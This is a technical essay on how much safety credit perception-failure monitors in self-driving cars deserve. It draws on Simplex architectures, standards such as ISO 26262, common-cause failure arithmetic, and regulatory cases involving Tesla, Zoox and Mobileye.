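The table below shows the results for image matching with τ = 0.6. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates, assuming those rates are shares of all frames, as their totals imply.

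| Detector | *L*_offer / *L*_deny | Share of route with autonomy | Frames with a detector error, whole route | Frames with a detector error, autonomous part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older (SVM) | 1 | 41% | 43% | 30% |
| Older (SVM) | 3 | 24% | 43% | 26% |
| Newer (MS-CNN) | 1 | 33% | 51% | 43% |
| Newer (MS-CNN) | 3 | 18% | 51% | 41% |

With the newer detector, giving a person control for two thirds of the route lowered the error rate on the remaining third only from 51% to 43%. Gurău and colleagues suspect that some of these errors were real pedestrians that the lidar detector had missed, which the labels would count as false detections.

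The records did capture problems tied to specific places. One bicycle rack always caused false detections, and images were often too dark inside tunnels and too bright at their exits. The GPS-only version can identify such places before the trip starts, which leaves plenty of time for a handover. Because it doesn't use images, a dark image can't affect it, but it also can't respond to current conditions such as fog.

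Neither version is ready to control handovers. In one setting with the newer detector, the decision changed every metre on average, or every 0.07 seconds at 50 km/h. If a driver needs 15 seconds to take over, each decision would have to hold for hundreds of metres.

### Switching to a simpler, trusted system

In the Simplex arrangement, a complex system normally controls the vehicle, and a simpler system that engineers can verify takes over near danger. The computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered it for control systems. A later version, Perception Simplex, applies it to obstacle detection with a lidar program based on geometry. The program is guaranteed to detect an obstacle of height *y* at distance *x* if

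*y* ≥ *kx* + *b*,

where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the algorithm. Obstacles therefore have to be taller to be detectable farther away, and this limits how fast the car can safely drive. If the learned detector misses a dangerous obstacle that the lidar program has found, the car brakes to a full stop. Unlike a failure predictor, this arrangement finds the missed object itself.

But the lidar program can't determine which lane an obstacle is in, so the car may stop for something harmless in the next lane. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) lets the safety system use lane boundaries from the learned system. The safety system then brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane, releases the accelerator for those in adjacent lanes and ignores the rest. It can also send the obstacle's location to the planner, which can then try to find a safe path before the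 car stops.

Using a learned output in a safety system normally undermines its guarantee. The paper's safety theorem permits it if the lane detector is independent of the obstacle detector, meaning that neither uses the other's output, directly or through other components. Then

P(unsafe result | obstacle detector wrong, lane detector right) = 0.

The safety system backs up the obstacle detector, so it must not use the output of any component that feeds the detector. Otherwise, one fault could affect both.

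Independence here describes how the components are connected, not how often they fail together. Lane and obstacle detection can use the same sensors, and in the main experiment one network produced both outputs. Glare could make both wrong at once, and the theorem does not cover that case. Let *f*₁ be the probability that a lane error leads to an unsafe result, *f*₂ the same for an obstacle error, and *f*₃ the probability that a lane error corrupts the safety system. If both detectors are wrong, the probabilities of an unsafe result are:

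| System | Formula | With *f*₁ = 0.2, *f*₂ = 0.9, *f*₃ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Learned system alone | *f*₁ + *f*₂ − *f*₁*f*₂ | 0.92 |
| Synergistic Simplex | *f*₁ + *f*₂*f*₃ − *f*₁*f*₂*f*₃ | 0.56 |
| Perception Simplex | *f*₁ | 0.20 |

The numbers in the last column are only illustrative, but Synergistic Simplex can never be safer than Perception Simplex when both detectors fail. The guarantee also assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles are either still or moving away from the car, so it doesn't cover a pedestrian who steps into the road.

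Bansal and colleagues tested the arrangement in a driving simulator in clear daylight, with ten runs per setting. They made the learned system miss a stationary obstacle by replaying its actions from an empty road. With the obstacle in the car's lane, the learned system crashed every time, while both Simplex versions always stopped. With the obstacle in a neighbouring lane, none of the systems crashed, but Perception Simplex completed only 10% of the routes and Synergistic Simplex 70%. In a separate simulator, sending the obstacle's location to the planner let the car finish 29 of 39 routes.

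*Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar arrangement with two monitors. The Function Monitor compares the results of several learned perception models within a zone around the car that grows with its speed. The Anomaly Monitor checks camera images for unfamiliar objects or behaviour and is meant to switch the car to a simple lidar program that groups points into shapes. If the car can't resolve a problem, a remote operator can take over.

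The researchers tested the monitors separately on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park. In one test, they put a box in the road with a picture of a car on it. The camera model detected a truck and the lidar model detected no vehicle, so the Function Monitor triggered an emergency stop. In the other, the Anomaly Monitor stopped the car for a person lying in the road. After the researchers retrained the perception model on that recording, it recognised the person and the monitor no longer raised an alarm.

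These demonstrations provide no miss rate or false-alarm rate. Aslam and colleagues also did not test the switch to the lidar program, the main step in the proposed fallback. Similar monitors are now used on robots that learn whole manipulation tasks, but in the real-robot tests in *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) only recorded the alarms and did not use them to change the robot's actions.

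### When people stop responding to alarms

If a person has to respond, the share of failures they act on is

monitor's recall × share of those alarms the person acts on.

Lowering a monitor's alarm threshold to raise recall can make the whole system less safe if the added false alarms lead the driver to ignore warnings. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of failures, but raises so many false alarms that the driver ignores half of all warnings. The driver responds to only 40% of failures. If the monitor instead catches 60% of failures and the driver acts on 90% of warnings, the driver responds to 54%. Gurău and colleagues point out that missed failures also reduce trust.

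One remedy is to let the vehicle slow down automatically after a weak alarm and interrupt the driver only for a strong or lasting one. But waiting to see whether an alarm lasts leaves less time to react. At 50 km/h, waiting one second adds 14 metres to the stopping distance.

Automatic braking doesn't depend on the driver heeding a warning, but unnecessary braking can disturb passengers and surprise the driver behind. In 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that the agency closed it in July 2026, citing a low demonstrated hazard.

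### When the fallback needs the same camera

A fallback can fail for the same reason as the system it replaces. If mud covers a car's front camera, a separate monitor may raise an alarm and the car may decide to pull over. But if the car uses the same camera to check whether the hard shoulder is empty, it could hit a vehicle parked there. *Physical AI* (2026) warns that a shared sensing failure can invalidate both the decision to act and the fallback, and recommends testing safeguards together as well as separately.

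*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) addresses this problem before any alarm occurs. Its example is a delivery drone that lands when its vision fails. Landing blind in a wood or on a road would be dangerous, so the drone must always stay within reach of a safe landing place.

At each step, their controller computes two plans, one for the normal task and one for the fallback. The fallback plan may use only measurements that don't depend on the learned perception system, such as those from a motion sensor. It must end in a "recovery set", a group of states in which the robot can stay safe without that system, such as standing still in a field. The controller changes the normal plan as little as possible to keep a fallback available. As a result, the robot may fly a longer route around a wood even when the vision system works perfectly.

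The controller also allows for ordinary perception errors up to a chosen limit, and the monitor triggers the fallback when it estimates that the errors have exceeded that limit. Raising the limit triggers the fallback less often but makes normal driving or flying more cautious. Sinha and colleagues set the alarm threshold with conformal prediction, so the guarantee depends on having examples of the new conditions. It also requires the remaining sensors to stay accurate. A drone that needs GPS to find its landing field would lose its fallback if the GPS failed along with the camera.

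## Counting a monitor in a vehicle safety case

Before a driverless vehicle goes into service, its maker has to explain why it is safe enough. *Building a credible case for safety*, by Favaro, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, describes how Waymo does this with a safety case, a formal explanation, with evidence, of how the company decides that a vehicle is ready. If the vehicle has a failure monitor, an assessor must decide how much the monitor lowers the risk of a silent failure. Engineers call this reduction the credit for the monitor.

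The credit depends on more than recall. Let *F* be the rate of perception failures that would end in a crash, *r* the monitor's recall on them and *s* the share of correct alarms after which the vehicle avoids the crash. Let *A* be the rate of false alarms and *h* the chance that a false alarm itself causes a crash. Then

remaining crash rate = *F* × (1 − *r* × *s*) + *A* × *h*.

Suppose a detector has one such failure every 10,000 hours. The monitor catches 80% of them, and braking prevents a crash after 90% of those alarms. This leaves 0.28 crashes per 10,000 hours, a 3.6-fold reduction. If the monitor also makes the vehicle brake needlessly once an hour, and one in 100,000 of these events leads to a crash, that adds 0.10 crashes over the same period. The total is 0.38, so the assessor should credit the monitor with a 2.6-fold reduction.

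### Rating a missed pedestrian

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a common way to rank what can go wrong with a product. Engineers list each way a component can fail, with its cause and effect. They rate the severity of the effect, how often the cause occurs and how hard the failure is to detect, each from 1 to 10. A detection rating of 10 means nothing detects the failure. Multiplying the three ratings gives a "risk priority number" of up to 1,000.

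A detector might output no box for a pedestrian on an unlit road, causing a collision at full speed. The company's rating table might give this failure a detection rating of 10 if there is no monitor, 7 if the monitor catches at least 60% of failures, 5 for at least 90% and 3 for at least 99%.

| | No monitor | Monitor with 80% recall | Monitor with 99.5% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | 10 | 10 | 10 |
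| Occurrence | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Detection | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Risk priority number | 400 | 280 | 120 |
| Undetected, per 1,000 failures | 1,000 | 200 | 5 |

The better monitor cuts undetected failures 200-fold, but the risk priority number falls only to 30% of its original value. That number is the product of ratings that are only ranks, so it helps engineers decide what to fix first but doesn't measure risk.

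In a traditional design FMEA, the detection rating describes how likely engineers are to find the weakness in tests before production. The handbook that the American and German car industries published jointly in 2019 covers alarms during driving in a supplementary analysis called "monitoring and system response". The monitoring rating in that analysis also takes into account whether the vehicle or driver reacts in time. The handbook replaced the risk priority number with a table of priorities for action.

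A rating based on recall also leaves out false alarms. A monitor that always raises the alarm catches every failure and would earn the best possible rating. At 95% recall, TRIM would get a respectable 5 in the example, even though it raises false alarms on three quarters of good frames.

Engineers should also give each cause its own row, since an average recall can hide a weakness such as half-hidden pedestrians in clear images.

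### What the standards require about dependence

ISO 26262 (second edition, 2018) is the main safety standard for electrical and electronic faults in road vehicles. It defines two kinds of dependent failure. In a cascading failure, one component's failure causes another's, as when a detector overloads the computer it shares with its monitor and the monitor stops running. In a common-cause failure, a single event or root cause makes both components fail, as when mud covers a camera that the detector and monitor share.

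The standard calls the absence of cascading failures "freedom from interference". Independence also requires the absence of common-cause failures. A monitor with its own computer and power supply may be free from interference but not independent, because darkness could cause both it and the perception network to miss the same pedestrian.

ISO 26262 grades safety requirements from A to D, with D the most demanding. Engineers may divide a requirement between two components, for example by replacing one grade D requirement with two grade B requirements, but only if the components are sufficiently independent. They have to support the claim of independence with a dependent-failure analysis, which looks for links such as shared resources, shared inputs and identical parts. The analysis is mostly qualitative, so it produces a list of causes and countermeasures instead of a correlation between the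 components' failures.

If one component performs the function and the other safeguards it, the standard recommends giving the safeguard the higher grade. A company therefore can't simply attach an experimental monitor to a detector and relax the requirements on the detector.

Many perception failures involve no fault in this sense. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, pointed out that a vehicle with working hardware and bug-free software can still crash by making an unsafe decision. They wrote that no standard covered such decisions.

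ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but isn't good enough for the situation. It calls the circumstances that expose such a weakness "triggering conditions". Low sun may be a triggering condition for a detector, and engineers who want credit for a monitor need to find out whether low sun also makes the monitor fail to raise an alarm. Checking ISO 26262's list of shared parts would not tell them, because two networks on separate computers with separate cameras can both be poor at detecting people against the sun.

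ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) applies these ideas to machine learning. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. It covers the safety requirements, data, testing and safety argument for AI components in road vehicles. A learned monitor is one of these components, so the safety case can't assume it is reliable and needs evidence about its training data and errors.

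UL 4600, whose third edition appeared in 2023, is a standard for the safety cases of autonomous products. It lists topics that a safety case must address, including common causes of failure in redundant systems, and it requires an independent assessment. It doesn't set a numerical pass mark, so two competent assessors could give a monitor different amounts of credit for the same evidence.

### Why one shared failure in ten limits the gain to tenfold

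IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems from which ISO 26262 derives, offers a way to put a number on common causes. The common-cause factor, β, is the share of a component's failures whose cause also disables its partner. If *m* is the monitor's miss rate on all the other failures, then

undetected failure rate = failure rate × [β + (1 − β) × *m*].

The table shows how many times rarer undetected failures become when engineers add the monitor:

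| Miss rate on the other failures | β = 0 | β = 0.02 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| 10% | 10 | 8.5 | 5.3 |
| 1% | 100 | 34 | 9.2 |
| 0% | no undetected failures | 50 | 10 |

With β = 0.1, even a monitor that catches every failure without a shared cause can reduce undetected failures by at most a factor of ten. Improving its miss rate from 10% to 1% would reduce them by a factor of ten if there were no shared causes, but by less than a factor of two here. At that point, engineers would gain more by removing a shared cause.

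The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 has a scoring method for estimating β. Engineers give points for measures such as physical separation and different technology, and the total determines a β between 1% and 10% for sensors. These values are for random hardware failures, such as two pressure sensors corroding in the same damp cabinet. They weren't derived from neural networks, so an assessor can't justify taking 1% from the table on the grounds that a monitor has a different architecture.

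The available measurements are a reason for caution. Cao and colleagues' lidar detector missed 28% of the nearby objects that their camera detector missed, despite using a different sensor. This figure corresponds to the whole bracket in the formula, not to β alone, but it still limits the gain to less than fourfold.

A miss rate measured on real failures already includes the shared causes, so adding β to it would count them twice.

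The factor is still useful for deciding what to improve. Suppose a monitor misses 30 of 200 failures, and engineers trace 20 of those misses to images with no trace of the pedestrian or other sign of danger. Then β is 20/200, or 10%, and *m* is 10/180, or 5.6%. Better training might eliminate the other 10 misses, but these 20 will remain until the monitor gets information from another source.

A cause counts towards β only if it makes the detector fail and the monitor miss the failure. The share of failures that happen in the dark is therefore a poor estimate of β, because darkness may also set off the monitor's alarm.

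### What a detector and its monitor may share

A monitor with its own weights, training images and architecture can still have many links to the detector:

| Shared | How both can fail | What an assessor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | The pedestrian leaves no trace in the image | The monitor's misses in each condition, using failure labels from another sensor |
| Lens dirt | A smear hides one person while the rest of the image looks normal | Tests with real mud, water and insects |
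| Labels | The annotators overlooked the same people in both training sets | A second annotation of a random sample, with lidar or the whole video |
| Pretrained weights | Both networks inherit the same blind spot | Each supplier's record of starting weights and datasets |
| Simulator | Engineers train and test both without realistic glare or smoke | The same tests with real sensors |
| Team | The engineers forget the same situation, such as a person lying in the road | A hazard list from people who did not build the detector |
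| Computer | An overload or a wrong clock delays both outputs | Tests in which engineers overload or stop the computer |

Training the monitor separately from the detector removes shared weights, and using new images with new annotations may remove shared labelling errors. Changing the architecture removes none of the other links between the two. A monitor can therefore be fully external, meaning that it doesn't read the detector's activations, and still not be independent as ISO 26262 defines it.

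Bloomfield and colleagues ran into the simulator problem with a self-driving golf cart. A lidar safety monitor was meant to brake for obstacles in the camera's blind spot. In laboratory tests, it sometimes missed an obstacle there or measured the distance badly. The monitor sent a braking signal only after the researchers moved the obstacle, and the recorded data showed that the cart should have stopped much earlier.

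The blind-spot problem never appeared in their simulator, which covered only the 30 degrees straight ahead. Simulating the full lidar was too slow, and they considered the narrower view enough for the cases they were testing. A safety case based on the simulator alone would have credited the monitor with detecting obstacles that it couldn't reliably detect.

### Tesla's warning about degraded cameras

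Tesla's FSD is the production system with the most public information about a failing monitor, although most of it comes from a regulator's investigation, not published tests. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the first stage of the investigation in March, FSD uses only cameras. Tesla introduced the monitor, called the degradation detection system, in mid-2021, when it began phasing out radar.

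Tesla started work on an update on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported a fatal crash from the previous November to the agency. By the company's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes under investigation if the cars had had it. It might not have prevented those three, and the analysis implies that it would have made no difference to the other six.

Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, in which the system did not detect the problem or warned the driver too late. In each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. These crashes are consistent with a shared failure, in which the same glare or dust defeats both the detector and the warning system. But a badly chosen alarm threshold could also explain them, and NHTSA has not published enough to distinguish the two.

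In an April 2025 earnings call, Tesla claimed that "direct photon-counting" eliminates the loss of camera performance in glare. NHTSA cited the claim without endorsing it. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had deployed the update to the degradation detection system or which cars had it. The agency also added six recent incidents that may be related when it opened the second stage.

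These are a regulator's concerns about the available data, not a finding that the system is defective. If NHTSA finds a safety defect and Tesla doesn't issue a recall, a panel would consider whether to force one, according to E&E News' *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla’s ‘full self-driving’ mode*.

An assessor can't calculate a miss rate from the crash file, because it contains only cases that ended in a crash. It leaves out every time a warning worked and every silent failure that did no harm. Tesla also told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, which the agency believes may have led to under-reporting.

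In its July letter, NHTSA asked for the numbers that an assessor would need. The request covers two versions of the monitor, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". For each, the agency wants:

- the sizes of the training, validation and test sets, and how many examples show fog, glare or airborne dust;
- the counts of correct alarms, false alarms, missed failures and correct silences;
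- the alarm threshold, and the reasons for any change to it.

The questions about training sets and thresholds suggest that both versions are trained classifiers. They would be external monitors if they shared no weights with FSD's perception network, but whether they do isn't public.

NHTSA also asked which conditions the system can't recognise, and how long it takes to detect a hazard that has come into view and then warn the driver. It asked for any studies behind a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A weaker alert could lower the share of warnings that drivers act on even if the monitor's recall stays the same. The agency separately asked whether Tesla's efforts to reduce false braking had caused more missed detections.

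NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to finish answering eight of the questions. The question about error counts was not one of the eight, so that answer was due on 12 August. Tesla can ask NHTSA to treat business information as confidential, so the counts may never become public.

### Zoox's collision checker

Zoox, which runs robotaxis, has a system closer to a second detector than to a failure predictor. Its safety case framework (Zoox, 2026) describes an extra layer that checks the main system's planned path "using its own perception and algorithms" and can intervene if the path isn't safe. Zoox calls this an independent check.

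Zoox's *Software Engineer* (2026), a job advertisement, adds that the collision avoidance system runs in parallel with the main AI. It processes raw sensor data with geometric algorithms and deep learning, and looks for obstacles along the intended path. Because it uses raw data, it doesn't depend on the main system's list of objects. But the advertisement refers to the vehicle's sensor suite as a whole, so the two systems probably share at least some sensors.

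Zoox combines the risks from driving software, vehicle hardware and operations into one estimate of how many miles the fleet drives per collision, injury and death. For the hardware, it follows ISO 26262 and calculates how well diagnostics cover known faults. For the driving software, it relies mainly on simulation and replayed recordings, weighted by how often each situation occurs on real roads.

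This approach avoids multiplying the failure rates of the main system and the checker. If both run in the simulation, the results include the errors they share, provided the simulated sensors fail as real ones do. Zoox acknowledges that perception-sensitive scenes are hard to simulate accurately, so it stages some on closed courses.

Outsiders can't check the result because, as The Next Web's *Zoox has shown its safety workings* (2026) points out, Zoox hasn't published its fleet's current figure or defined its goal of being "significantly safer than a human driver". Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026) notes that the framework reflects the company's own assumptions and is not an independent certification. Zoox told Axios that 3 million miles of driving give it quite high confidence in its predictions.

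That distance may be enough to check predictions about minor collisions, but not about deaths. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the human rate at one fatal accident per million hours, or about 30 million miles at their assumed average speed. At that rate, human drivers would average only 0.1 fatal accidents in 3 million miles.

The regulator's files describe incidents but don't give rates for the checker. The Next Web reports that Zoox recalled its software in 2026 after a robotaxi in Las Vegas did not recognise thick smoke and entered the scene of a fire. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Fail to Detect and Respond to Heavy Smoke* (2026) lists 105 affected units, the whole fleet. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), which Zoox submitted, describes this as the company's only such event.

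Smoke is a plausible common cause, since it can hide an obstacle from a camera and scatter a lidar's laser pulses. The collision checker may not have failed in this incident, because it is designed to detect obstacles in the vehicle's path and an empty, smoke-filled road may contain none. The incident still shows that a second perception system doesn't automatically cover hazards outside its task.

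An earlier recall involved Zoox software that could lose track of a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian, right next to the vehicle. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), Zoox argued that the risk did not extend to higher speeds, partly because "a separate, parallel system" detects impacts and alerts remote staff. This claim about the parallel system is narrow and relatively easy to test. The system does not count as protection against the first impact, because it responds only after one.

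Zoox has also had problems with false alarms. NHTSA quotes a March 2025 recall in which the company acknowledged that its software may have "incorrectly anticipated a collision and braked unnecessarily hard". The agency's file lists four collisions to which the vehicles contributed. All four involved vulnerable road users, and three caused injuries. It isn't clear which part of the software triggered the braking, but these collisions show that the false-alarm term in the credit formula can matter for safety as well as comfort.

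### Mobileye's two self-driving systems

Mobileye goes further than Zoox by separating the sensors as well. It announced in *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) that it was developing "two completely separate self-driving systems", one using only cameras and the other using radar and lidar. Mud on a camera lens or a pedestrian who doesn't show up in the image should therefore affect only the camera system.

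The claimed benefit comes from the company's 2017 paper, in which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed that at least two independent subsystems should be able to detect any object. They calculated that this would cut the driving data needed from about a billion hours to about 100,000.

This saving depends on the subsystems' errors being almost uncorrelated, which takes a great deal of work to prove. Separate sensors remove two rows from the table of shared causes but leave the others, such as labels, simulators and the team. Mobileye's phrase "completely separate" describes the design, and readers would need a published count of the objects that both systems missed to judge how separate the errors are.

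### The case for giving credit

Engineers can support modest claims about a monitor with little data if they measure its miss rate on real failures. For example, if a monitor catches 80 of 100 independent failures, they can be 95% confident that its true miss rate is below about 28%. That supports a claim that the monitor reduces undetected failures 3.6-fold, and testing this claim takes a hundred failures instead of billions of miles.

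Safety engineers already give credit to imperfect safeguards. Hardware diagnostics don't detect every fault, but ISO 26262 lets engineers count the faults that the diagnostics do detect. Refusing all credit to a learned monitor because it sometimes fails would hold it to a stricter standard and give companies less reason to install one.

Credit for a monitor is also easier to justify when it triggers a mild response, such as slowing down, because engineers can then tolerate more false alarms and set a lower threshold, which raises recall.

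### The case against

Confidence limits apply only to failures like those in the test, so 100 failures from one city in summer provide no evidence about snow, or about errors the detector shares with the reference. The evidence also no longer applies once an update changes the detector. The Next Web counted four Zoox software recalls in about 13 months.

A more basic objection is that a company can use the credit to justify a worse detector. Suppose a monitor with 80% recall is credited with a fivefold reduction in undetected failures, and the company then accepts a detector that fails five times as often. The calculated risk is unchanged, but it now depends on the monitor working as well on the road as it did in the test. If its recall on the road is only 50%, the vehicle will have two and a half times as many undetected failures as calculated in the safety case.

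These objections are convincing reasons not to claim large factors for the monitor or relax the detector's requirements, but they don't justify giving the monitor no credit. An assessor can leave the detector's own target unchanged and credit the monitor only in conditions where it has been tested, using the upper confidence limit on its miss rate in each condition.

For example, half of a detector's failures might happen on dark streets, 30% with half-hidden pedestrians and 20% in glare. Suppose tests show with 95% confidence that the monitor misses at most 10% of the first group and 60% of the second, and there are no tests in glare. The credited share of undetected failures is then

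0.5 × 10% + 0.3 × 60% + 0.2 × 100% = 43%,

or a 2.3-fold reduction before subtracting the harm from late responses and false alarms. Assuming that the monitor works as well in glare as in the dark would raise this to fourfold. Almost half of the remaining 43% comes from glare, so the company's next test drives should be towards a low sun.
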